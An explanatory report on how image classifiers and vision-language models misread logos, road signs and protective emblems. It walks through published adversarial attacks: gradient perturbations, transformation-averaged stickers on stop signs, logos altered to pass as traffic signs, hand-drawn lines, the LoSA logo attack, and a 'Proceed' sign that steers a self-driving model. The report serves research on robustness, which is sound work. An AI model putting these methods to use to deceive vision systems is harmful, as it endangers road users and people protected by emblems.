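# Why machine perception lacks human common sense, and how adversaries can exploit it with emblems and insignia

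## What recognition systems compute and what people add

Image recognition is the branch of computing that turns pictures into labels. Recognition systems display road signs to drivers, sort medical scans and pick out vehicles in aerial video. On a narrow task with plenty of training examples, they can match or beat people, but they also make errors that no attentive person would make. Many of these errors involve markings, meaning visible signs on an object, such as a shop logo, a road sign, a unit badge or the red cross on an ambulance. Some errors are accidental, while others happen because someone designed the marking to cause them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. The errors matter on the road and in war, where protective emblems such as the red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the law protects.

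### A ramen sign and a no-entry sign

The Japanese ramen chain Tenkaippin has signboards showing a red disc with a white brush stroke across it. In September 2018 a motorist parked at one branch photographed his dashboard, which was displaying a "Do Not Enter" symbol. SoraNews24 (2018) collected his post and an older one from the driver of a Honda N-BOX, and reported that the cars that react to the logo tend to have Honda Sensing, the company's package of driver-assistance features. This evidence is thin because motorists' photographs show that the warning appeared but not how often it does. The story is still easy to believe, because Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns owners that the display may show signs that "do not exist at all" when a nearby signboard or structure resembles a real sign in colour or shape.

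Nobody attacked these cars, and the logo does resemble a no-entry sign. SoraNews24's writer put the two side by side and found them "awfully similar". The writer had never worked out what the logo depicts (a cloud in front of the rising sun, perhaps, or the character for "one"). But people who cannot say what the drawing shows still know that it is a restaurant's sign and that they may drive in.

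### From pixels to a label

The simplest recognition system is a classifier, which scores an image for each label on a fixed list and reports the highest-scoring label. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* lists four kinds of sign that its cameras recognise: speed limit, stop, no overtaking and no entry. A toy classifier with those four labels can show the steps, although a real car's software is more complicated.

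A recognition system receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. An introductory lecture from Stanford CS231n (2025) uses a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In the most basic design, a linear classifier, each label has its own list of 3,072 weights. The program multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products to get the label's score. For "no entry", the weights might be positive for red values near the rim and for green and blue values across the middle, where the bar is white. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many layers of such weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, but they still take in pixel values and produce one score per label.

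Most classifiers then convert the scores into shares of 100%. The usual formula, the softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Suppose the ramen logo produced these scores:

| Label | Score | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.5 | 6% |
| Stop | 1.0 | 11% |
| No overtaking | 0.2 | 5% |
| No entry | 3.0 | 78% |

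The toy classifier gives "no entry" a confidence of 78%. That number reflects how far the label outscored the other three, not the chance that a no-entry sign is there. The four shares add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, and "ramen restaurant" gets no share because it is not on the list. The shares also depend only on the differences between the scores, so subtracting ten from all four would leave them unchanged, even though the lower scores would mean that every label fits the picture far worse.

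Designers can add a label for "none of these" or discard weak scores. A car that reads road signs needs a safeguard like this, because otherwise its dashboard would display a sign for every tree. But the system has to learn the boundary between "no entry" and "none of these" from examples too.

### Training, and what test accuracy covers

A training algorithm, not a person, sets the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual procedure. Developers give the algorithm a large set of labelled examples, and it adjusts the weights to minimise a loss function, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the share that the model gave to the correct label. The loss would be about 0.25 if the picture behind the table were a no-entry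 sign, and about 2.2 if it were a stop sign, which received only 11%. The larger loss would make the algorithm shift the weights further. The algorithm repeats this process over the whole set many times.

The training loss does not measure whether a system has learned what a road sign is for. Any pattern of pixels that separates the labels in the training pictures will lower the loss, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with markings this explains.

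Before deployment, developers test the model on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Its test accuracy is the proportion it labels correctly, so a model that gets 990 out of 1,000 right scores 99%. The test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same cameras, range of weather and decisions about what to photograph. A score of 99% is therefore good evidence of how the model will do on similar pictures. If the collection holds only road signs, the score doesn't show how the model will label restaurant signs, because the test included none.

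*DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacks against traffic-sign recognition, also notes that a classifier trained only on traffic signs is reliable, at best, for traffic signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) tested a sign classifier on logos that were not in its training set, using 100 randomly transformed copies of each. The reported label changed from copy to copy, with low confidence on average. This failure is fairly benign, because a system that discarded low-confidence results would have ignored much of it. Tenkaippin's logo is a worse case, presumably because it looks so much like one sign on the list.

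Cars on sale also do badly with genuine road signs in some trials. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, found that the MG ZS displayed the wrong speed limit one time in four (Hyde, 2026, *Speed limit warning fail*). A Belgian road-safety group reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's supervised self-driving system (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds*). Neither result isolates the classifier's errors, because outdated map data, low sun or dirt on the windscreen can also make a car display the wrong limit.

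### Detectors and vision-language models

A classifier like the toy one needs a picture already cropped around the sign, but a camera on a moving car captures the whole street. A detector handles this by finding objects in the image, drawing a box around each, and giving each box a label and a score. It reports only the boxes whose scores pass a threshold, so it may report none.

Developers train a vision-language model on images and text together. It can match a picture against labels that a user types in, or answer a question about the picture in sentences, so it can answer "ramen restaurant" even if nobody put that label on a list in advance. A drawback is that words in the scene can influence the output. A person reading an instruction on a sign would want to know who was holding it, but *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University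 of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a self-driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it.

### What a person uses to read an emblem

Common sense, in perception, is the everyday knowledge of objects, purposes and situations that people use to judge what they see and to notice when it makes no sense. A no-entry sign exists to keep vehicles out of a road, so people expect to see it on a post at the mouth of a street, where a highway authority would put it. The ramen sign belongs to a restaurant and has customers' cars parked in front of it, and a restaurant has little reason to forbid its customers to enter. A driver who mistook the disc for a road sign would notice this within a second or two and look again. The toy classifier has no step at which it could look again, and it sends the highest-scoring label to the dashboard.

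Honda's manual describes how a camera can read a speed limit sign correctly and the system can still show the driver a limit that doesn't apply. The system may show the limit from a sign that stands close to the car's lane but governs an exit or a side road. It may also go wrong when a smaller plate restricts the limit to certain weather, hours or vehicle types, or to a school zone. In these cases the system does not work out which vehicles a limit applies to and when, as drivers do from the sign's position and likely purpose.

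Common sense alone cannot tell people what an emblem officially means, because the meaning is a convention they have to learn. Someone who has never heard of the red crystal cannot deduce its meaning from its shape, but can see that it appears on tents and ambulances, guess that it is official and medical, and hesitate before treating it as decoration.

The ambition to give a machine this sort of knowledge goes back to John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The paper proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which McCarthy and Minsky described as a system that people would instruct by telling it facts as well as giving it orders.

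### Errors that someone designs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Tenkaippin's logo is not one, because its designers did not intend it to mislead a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as altered inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction, often without any difference that people can perceive. Markings can work even when people see them. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) gives the example of a stop sign with a few graffiti marks, which a human driver will ignore but which can make a driver-assistance system misclassify the sign if someone chose them for that purpose. People discount the marks because they know what graffiti is.

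A misreading is a machine output that differs from what people take a marking to mean when they have time to look. The time condition is necessary because people also make mistakes at a glance. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues against defining an error as a departure from the human answer, because it would then be impossible by definition to fool a human. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, also have correct answers regardless of what people reply. But a red disc with a white bar means "no entry" only by human agreement, so people cannot be collectively wrong about its meaning.

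An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds if the classifier labels the sign as anything else. A targeted attack has to produce one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is normally harder but gives the attacker more control. In *Rogue Signs*, the classifier gave unaltered logos shifting labels with low confidence. After the researchers modified the logos through optimisation, it gave each one the intended label with high confidence. It classified one logo as a "no passing" sign and a custom sign with the words "Hello, World" as a stop sign, both with a reported confidence of 1.0. As *DARTS* observes of its own altered logos, such an object is in a sense equivalent to a real traffic sign for the classifier.

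Attackers also differ in what they know about a model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change to any pixel would change any score. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, and say that researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst case. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, but that can be enough. *SLANT* (2024) describes a method of searching for existing logos that disturb a vision-language model's judgement when pasted into the corner of an image, and the method requires only the ability to query the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term gray-box for the range between the two, where an attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters.

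### Three kinds of misreading

Whether by accident or design, a system can misread a marking in three ways:

- It misses the marking. Snow covers a stop sign and the dashboard stays blank.
- It reports the marking as something else. The numerals on a sign are blurred, and a limit of 50 appears as 80.
- It reports an emblem where there is only a harmless marking. A ramen logo becomes a no-entry sign.

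Harmless markings have also caused trouble for other systems. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) reported that, if a Burger King campaign is to be believed, a Tesla on Autopilot slowed for the chain's sign as if it were a stop sign. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* described a controlled test in which researchers added text to an ordinary vehicle, and a drone's vision-language model identified it as a police car from a specific department.

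The detector's threshold determines both which real signs it misses and which phantom signs it reports. Suppose a clean no-entry sign scores 0.95, a snow-covered one 0.55 and the ramen logo 0.78. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector misses the snowy sign and reports the logo as a sign. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 recovers the snowy sign but keeps the phantom, while raising it to 0.8 removes the phantom but misses every sign that snow or shadow has dimmed. No threshold gets all three right, because the logo scores higher than the snowy sign. With protective emblems, the equivalent errors are failing to recognise an ambulance and labelling an ordinary lorry as one.

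## How a marking can be made that people read correctly and a machine does not

To cause one of these errors on purpose, an attacker has to move a score across a threshold, or past the score of a rival label, without changing what people take the marking to mean. This is possible because each score depends on thousands of small contributions. An attacker can make many changes, each too small for people to care about, that together determine the result.

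### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument about linear classifiers, and a toy program that detects one emblem illustrates the arithmetic. The program takes a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Half of the pixels have a weight of +0.01 and the other half −0.01. The program adds up the weighted values and reports "emblem" if the total is above zero. A clean photograph of the emblem scores +3.

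An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 0.05 from the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.05 to the brightness of every pixel with a negative weight. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but 10,000 of them lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, and the program no longer reports an emblem. On a screen with 256 levels of brightness, 0.05 is about 13 levels, so people see a light grain over the picture but still recognize the emblem.

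Random grain of the same strength has almost no effect. Some of its shifts raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.05 instead of 5. A model can therefore work well despite dust and cheap cameras but still fail when someone has calculated the direction of every shift.

The attacker could also shift only 1,000 pixels, a tenth of the picture, by 0.5 each. The score again falls by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. A shift of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so anyone can see it, but it covers a small area and might pass for a sticker or a patch of dirt. Faint changes everywhere and bold changes in a small area are thus two forms of the same attack. This toy example ignores the limits on pixel values (a pixel at 0.3 cannot darken by 0.5) and the variation in a trained model's weights from pixel to pixel, which means a sticker does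 more damage in some places than in others.

Making an emblem bold does little to protect it. With these weights, a score of +3 means that the positively weighted pixels are on average only 0.06 brighter than the negatively weighted ones. The emblem may be a dark shape on a white background, but the program uses only the small part of that contrast that matches its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

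The researchers also tried this on a trained model, a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the full range, in whichever direction most hurt the classifier's accuracy, the error rate rose to 99%. This shift is five times as large as the one in the toy example, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

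A neural network has no single list of weights that leads from pixels to score, so an attacker with white-box access uses the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with each pixel of a given picture. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raised the loss. One of their neural networks then mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, changed its label for one picture after they shifted each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

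Researchers dispute whether small shifts add up this simply inside a deep network. The explanation assumes that the network behaves like one linear sum near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the altered image seems to lie many linear regions away from the original, and the network uses a different linear formula in each region. The toy example shows that small changes can flip a label, but it doesn't establish why deep networks are vulnerable to them. A rival explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a small change can reverse.

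### The attacker's problem, written out

Two papers from 2017 turned this idea into a method for real objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, worked on 3D-printed models, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked on road signs. With the notation simplified, the problem they set out to solve is to choose the change δ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

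> average over views *t* of log P( wrong label | *t*( *x* + *M*·δ ) ) − λ × size of δ

Here *x* is a picture of the unaltered object, and δ is a list of amounts to add to its pixels. The mask, *M*, is a list of ones and zeros that confines the change to a permitted area. The attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't repaint the street behind it, so the mask is zero everywhere except on the sign. P is the share of its confidence that the model gives to the chosen wrong label. The last term subtracts a penalty for large changes, weighted by λ. With a high λ, people are less likely to notice the change, but it is also less likely to work. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the share given to the correct label.

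The letter *t* stands for one way in which a camera might see the object, with a particular distance, angle, lighting and amount of camera noise. Athalye and colleagues named the averaging over these views expectation over transformation, "expectation" being the statistical term for an average over random possibilities. Suppose that an attacker has two candidate markings, and that they earn these shares for the wrong label:

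| View | Marking A | Marking B |
|---|---|---|
| From the front, in daylight | 99% | 60% |
| From one side | 5% | 60% |
| At dusk | 5% | 60% |
| Average of the logarithms | −2.00 | −0.51 |

An attacker who tests only the front view picks marking A, which fails when the camera moves or the light fades. An attacker who uses the averaged objective picks marking B, which the machine mislabels in all three views. The logarithm is close to zero for a share near 100% and falls steeply as the share nears zero, so a slightly better result in one view can't make up for a very bad result in another.

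With white-box access, the attacker's program draws a batch of random views, averages their gradients, adjusts the change a little and repeats. With black-box access, it has to try candidate changes and keep the ones that score better.

Averaging over views makes the marking more conspicuous. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change, so an image that must work under rotation, movement and rescaling needs more alteration than one that must work only under rotation. The method also does not guarantee that the marking will work in views outside the range the attacker chose.

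### Printed pages and a turtle

The physical experiments that established these methods date from 2016 to 2023. They used image classifiers from that period, and several teams trained their own. None of the results below comes from the software in a production car.

Until 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks with small changes to images had fed the altered images to the model as files. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. A program then cropped each picture and passed it to Google's Inception v3 classifier. The researchers pointed the phone roughly straight at the page under normal indoor lighting, but did not otherwise control the conditions. They used 102 randomly chosen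 images in each experimental setting.

The attacks did not account for the camera. One moved every pixel a single step in the direction that raised the loss. Another took many small steps towards the label the classifier considered least likely for that picture, so that a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. The table shows how often the classifier's top label was correct, with step sizes in brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

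| Attack and largest shift per pixel | Altered image, as a file | Altered image, photographed | Clean image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many steps, 4 levels | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The crude attack worked almost as well after the images were printed and photographed. The refined attack was close to perfect on the image files, but with changes of 4 levels, the machine recognized photographs of altered images about as well as photographs of clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues think that many-step methods such as this one find subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. In a separate test on files, changing the brightness or contrast did little to weaken the attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the refined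 ones.

For a time it was unclear whether physical attacks could be reliable. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that one group argued in 2017 that such attacks do not easily survive realistic changes of view, and that the averaging methods appeared soon afterwards. *Rogue Signs*, the 2018 paper on altered logos, compared averaging with a standard method that considers a single view, using each to alter 1,000 pictures of real traffic signs. The single-view method initially succeeded in 96.38% of cases and averaging in 99.07%. When the researchers applied random changes to the altered images, the single-view method lost 89.75% of its successes and averaging lost 3.6%. The random changes were presumably of the same kinds that averaging had allowed for, which favours that method, but the gap is very large.

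Athalye and colleagues started with 1,000 flat images from ImageNet. They altered each one to make the classifier, again Inception v3, give a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested it under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, lighting, noise and movement. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. Next they simulated ten solid objects, with 20 wrong labels for each, and let the program change only their surface colours. The average success rate fell to 83.4%.

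They then made two of the objects with a commercial colour 3D printer. The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so the researchers included colour errors among the random views. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and called it a turtle in 2%. It called the baseball an espresso in 59%, something else in 31% and a baseball in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time.

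When the classifier didn't label the turtle a "rifle", it often chose "revolver" or "holster" instead. When it missed the target label for the baseball, it often chose "coffee" or "bakery". The altered surface evidently moved the classifier towards a family of related labels, so it usually still got the object wrong when it missed the exact target.

The turtle also shows how researchers tend to treat the question of whether people still recognise an altered object. Athalye and colleagues limited the change with a measure of colour difference that roughly follows human perception, and they acknowledge that some of their altered images look noticeably different from the originals. They do not report asking people what the objects were. This isn't necessary for the turtle, because it still has the shape of a turtle. It is less clear that people would still read a flat marking correctly, because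 the attack alters the same lines and colours that carry its meaning.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues made the alteration look like something that people already ignore. They shaped it like graffiti or abstract art, hoping that drivers would see a vandalised stop sign and stop. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. Because simulated views alone may miss real physical effects, they averaged over both synthetic variations and photographs of signs from different distances and angles. They also found that position matters, as the unequal weights of a real model would suggest. They made a first pass over the whole sign to locate the areas where the classifier was most sensitive, and put the stickers there.

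The team altered signs to make the classifier label them "Speed Limit 45", then photographed each one from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Black and white stickers in an abstract pattern produced that label from all 15 positions. A version that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" like ordinary graffiti produced it from 10. In a drive-by test, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and the team classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers produced "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames. The classifier labeled a clean sign correctly throughout.

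These rates reflect only which label ranked first, and sometimes it led by a small margin. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% confidence and "Stop" 31%. A system that discarded low-confidence results would have rejected both.

Other conditions of the experiment also favored the attacker. The team had white-box access to the classifier, which they had trained themselves on 17 types of American road sign and which had a test accuracy of 91%. They cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had when they designed the stickers. With looser crops, the average rate for the target label fell to 70%, although 90% of the images were still misclassified. Because the team supplied the crops, the experiment did not test whether a detector would have found the sign. Results were broadly similar on a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs,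 where the attack succeeded in 80% of the standing positions and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

Stickers also fooled the Inception v3 classifier on household objects. With a single sticker added, it labeled a microwave a "phone" in nine of ten photographs. With another, it labeled a coffee mug a "cash machine" in 71.4% of photographs.

### Logos that become road signs

A stop sign with stickers on it is still a sign the classifier was trained to recognize. *Rogue Signs* instead altered logos, which a traffic-sign classifier has no reason to label, to make the classifier detect a traffic sign where there was none.

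The optimisation followed the same pattern as before, but the researchers also set a minimum size for the change, because a very small change can disappear in printing and filming. For custom signs such as the "Hello, World" one, the program began with a blank disc and could fill the letters with any colours, since there was no original appearance to preserve.

For the road test, the team printed posters 30 inches square, stuck them on a pole and drove towards them at about 10 miles an hour with a camera behind the windscreen. Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, they used an automatic detector to find the signs, although it was a simple one that looks for circles. Their summary gives a physical success rate of over 95%, which is accurate for altered traffic signs (95.74% of the frames in which the detector found something) and custom signs (95.24%), but the rate for altered logos was only 56.60%.

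This figure is the most relevant one in the paper for emblems and badges, and it is much lower than the headline figure. A plausible reason is that a logo has to stay recognizable, so the program has less freedom to alter it than it has with a blank disc. But the team drove past only two examples of each kind, so the low figure might also reflect one awkward logo. *DARTS*, the longer paper on the same work, claims real-world success rates above 90%. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that a later group widened the random variation and produced signs that passed for speed limits.

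*DARTS* also describes a trick that needs no adversarial example. Lenticular printing uses the ridged plastic found on postcards whose picture changes as they tilt. A sign made this way can show one picture to a driver and another to a camera mounted at a different angle. The driver and the classifier may then each identify their picture correctly.

### Lines that anyone can draw

All of these attacks needed a printer. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* needed only a marker pen because it used only straight black lines. The program scatters random lines over a picture, keeps those whose position most affects the loss, and continues adjusting them. To allow for a shaky hand, it can compute the loss over several copies of the lines, each with its ends slightly displaced and parts missing. This is the same idea as averaging over camera views.

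The test used 500 ImageNet pictures and a small classifier from the widely used YOLO family. Adding one black line changed the top label in 15.2% of the pictures, four lines in 54.8%, nine in 81.8% and twelve in 87.8%. These figures count any change of label. Attacks meant to produce a specific wrong label worked poorly, probably because a few black lines are too limited for that.

Four people then copied the lines by eye onto printed pictures, and the researchers scanned the results. Only 65.9% of the untouched pictures kept their original label after printing and scanning, and the researchers dropped the rest. Among the remaining pictures whose labels the lines had changed in digital form, the hand-drawn copies also changed the label in 77.8% of cases when the program had allowed for drawing errors, and in 46.2% when it had not.

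Adding lines made the attack stronger on a computer but weaker on paper. With the allowance for errors, drawings of three to seven lines changed the label every time, while drawings of eight to twelve lines did so in 68.4% of cases. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. With four participants and this much filtering, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it makes sense that drawings with more lines worked less often.

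A last test used a real paper cup, which the classifier labelled "beer glass" with a confidence of 0.87. Four students followed a printed guide to put strips of black tape around the cup without touching it. Despite visible mistakes, all their copies changed the label, mostly to "bucket" or "paintbrush". An attacker may therefore not need to deface the object if the camera's picture includes enough of its surroundings.

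### A logo that keeps its outline

Current work has moved on to vision-language models, where the attacker can choose any wrong label that the model can match to words. Attacks that put written words in the scene exploit this directly. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, use a familiar logo instead. Their attack, LoSA, keeps the logo's outline but changes its size, interior colours and position in the picture.

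The system receives each scene as both an ordinary photograph and an infrared image, and a vision-language model labels each image. The researchers set a hard test, counting an attack as successful only if both models give the same wrong label, which the attacker chose beforehand from about 30. The attacker has black-box access, but a generous form of it, because the models return their scores for every label and not just the top one. The table gives the success rates on four image collections, next to the best result among the rival methods the researchers tested.

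| Image collection | LoSA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 29.09% | 3.03% |
| RGBDT500 | 44.67% | 2.67% |
| LasHeR | 71.00% | 9.00% |
| CrowdHuman | 90.00% | 10.00% |

LoSA succeeds far more often than the methods it was compared with in every collection, but apart from a random patch, those methods were designed to attack detectors, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them for this task. LoSA's success rate also varies widely between collections. For CrowdHuman and LasHeR, the researchers kept only scenes that both models had labelled "person" before the attack. They did not restrict COCO in this way, and the attack succeeded in fewer than a third of its scenes. A single figure for how often altered logos work would therefore mean little.

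The attack also carried over to other tasks. Six captioning models given the same altered images described the target as present in 29.86% of cases for visible images and 41.11% for infrared ones, as judged by another language model.

In the paper's examples, the logos push the label towards the objects they depict. Evernote's elephant pushes it towards "elephant", Ferrari's horse towards "horse" and the umbrella of the insurer Travelers towards "umbrella". The models are in a sense right that there is an elephant in the picture, but they report it as the subject of the photograph, where a person would see someone with a logo on their shirt. This makes the result less surprising than a turtle being classified as a rifle. It is also unclear how much the new colours contribute, because Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for the same logos in their original colours. Placement seems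 to matter about as much as the designed interior pattern. In one set of tests, the joint rate fell from 71.17% to 50.39% without the pattern, and to 49.09% when the researchers fixed the logo's size and position.

Nobody has yet worn one of these logos in front of a camera. The researchers pasted them into the images digitally and left physical trials to future work. They designed and tested each logo for a single view, and the earlier experiments suggest that such a design may not work once printed. The program also made a new design for each pair of images, so the 90% figure does not show that one logo would work in different scenes. The pasted logo could extend past the edge of the person it was meant to be on. For the infrared image, the researchers used a learned conversion to estimate how the colours would look and did not measure real fabric.

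The evidence about people is limited here too. Volunteers rated how natural the altered logos looked and preferred them to the rival patches, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether anyone could still name the logo. The outline may well be enough to identify a well-known brand, but it would not be enough for an emblem whose colours are part of its meaning. People would have good reason to read a red cross in another colour as a different sign, even with its outline unchanged.

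## The view that machines misread because they lack knowledge of the world

The classifier that labelled a turtle "rifle" had learned which pixels go with which label, but it had no information about what turtles or rifles are. Several cognitive scientists and AI researchers think machines make such errors because they lack this kind of knowledge. They developed the view to explain the limits of machine intelligence in general, so applying it to emblems and road signs extends it a little.

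### Reading a marking by its cause

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus there, have defended this view for years. Davis and Marcus (2015) open a review of the field with questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. People answer these at once from everyday knowledge, which Davis and Marcus argue computer vision also needs. In one of their examples, a scene from *The Godfather*, a film producer finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. A program might label the object "horse", but viewers understand that someone put it there as a threat. The meaning of a no-entry sign or a red cross also depends on who put it there and why.

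Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) give the most detailed version of the view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which contrasts two approaches to intelligence. Pattern recognition looks for features shared by examples with the same label, in order to predict the label. Model-building works out how the world produces what we observe, then uses that model to explain, plan and imagine alternatives. They think human thought is fundamentally model-building. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a similar contrast in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023). She writes that people's mental models reflect the causes of events and not just correlations among them, which is how a driver can ask what would have happened if she hadn't stopped in time.

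Lake and colleagues describe understanding a scene as composing a story that explains it, using knowledge that appears in infancy. By two months, babies expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other (intuitive physics). Babies also expect people to have goals and pursue them efficiently (intuitive psychology). A driver who sees the ramen sign from the start of this report can use intuitive physics to recognize that the disc is a solid board that someone fixed in place. The driver can use intuitive psychology to infer that it is there because the owner wants customers to find the restaurant.

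For markings, the argument runs as follows:

1. People explain a scene by its causes, so they read a marking as something that someone made and displayed for a purpose.
2. A classifier computes a score for each label from the pixels. The maker and the purpose appear nowhere in the calculation.
3. The classifier therefore has no explanation that could turn out to be absurd, and nothing to check its answer against.
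4. It reports an absurd label in exactly the same way as a sensible one.

An engineer might try to fix such misreadings by adding rules, such as one that a red disc above a restaurant door is never a road sign. Lake and colleagues doubt that such rules can replace an understanding of goals. In their example, A walks towards a box and B blocks the way. A simple rule could label B as hindering A. But if the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know it, B is helping, and if A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. Each variation needs another exception, whereas someone who understands what A and B want can work out the answer.

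### The same disc in two places

The difference between the two approaches can be put into a formula. The classifiers in the earlier experiments are discriminative models, which go straight from the picture to a share for each label. A causal model instead asks how likely each cause was before anyone looked closely at the marking, and how well that cause would account for what the camera recorded. Bayes' rule combines the two:

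> P( cause | picture ) is proportional to P( picture | cause ) × P( cause )

Suppose a red disc with a white bar has only two possible causes, a no-entry sign and a restaurant's logo, and that it fits the sign three times as well as the logo (0.9 versus 0.3).

| Where the disc is | Chance of a road sign before looking closely | Chance of a road sign afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On a post at the mouth of a street | 95% | 98% |
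| Above a restaurant door | 1% | 3% |

In the second row, the road sign gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the logo gets 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, so the road sign has about 3% of the total. The disc has the same pixels in both rows, so a classifier that sees only the cropped disc would have to give the same answer in both cases.

The causal model would also give 3% to a genuine no-entry sign that a highway authority had mounted above the restaurant door. The strong expectations that remove phantom signs also work against genuine signs in unusual places. A person can be wrong for the same reason, but someone who is unsure can walk closer or ask.

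Lake and colleagues describe a system that recognises one kind of marking, handwritten characters, by modelling how they were drawn. The system, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it with pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it infers the strokes that probably produced it and uses them to recognise new examples. It did this as well as people and better than the deep networks of the time. The standard collection of handwritten digits, by contrast, has 6,000 training examples of each digit.

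This is good evidence that a machine can read simple markings by inferring what caused them. But the program covers only how someone made the marks, not why, and its designers supplied the idea of pen strokes. Reading a shop sign in a busy street would require much more.

### Marines under a cardboard box

A popular illustration of missing world knowledge comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Task & Purpose recounts the story in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game that any Marine could win by reaching and touching the robot undetected. According to Business Insider, the robot stood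 in the centre of a traffic circle.

Eight Marines took part, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. Another walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

A human sentry who had never seen a Marine hide in a box would still infer that something was moving it, because boxes do not cross roads by themselves. Lake and colleagues list movement that starts from rest among the cues babies use to tell living agents from objects. The DARPA system had learned what walking people look like, and a Marine hidden in a box does not look like a walking person.

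The story is still weaker evidence than it first appears. Scharre himself attributes the failure to distributional shift, in which a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. The system had trained on six days of Marines walking, which presumably included no somersaults. With more varied training, it might have detected the Marines without knowing why boxes move. The Marines also knew what the system had trained on, because they had supplied the data. The account rests on one official's memory of one day and gives no figures for how often the system raised false alarms. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, so it is no guide to current systems either.

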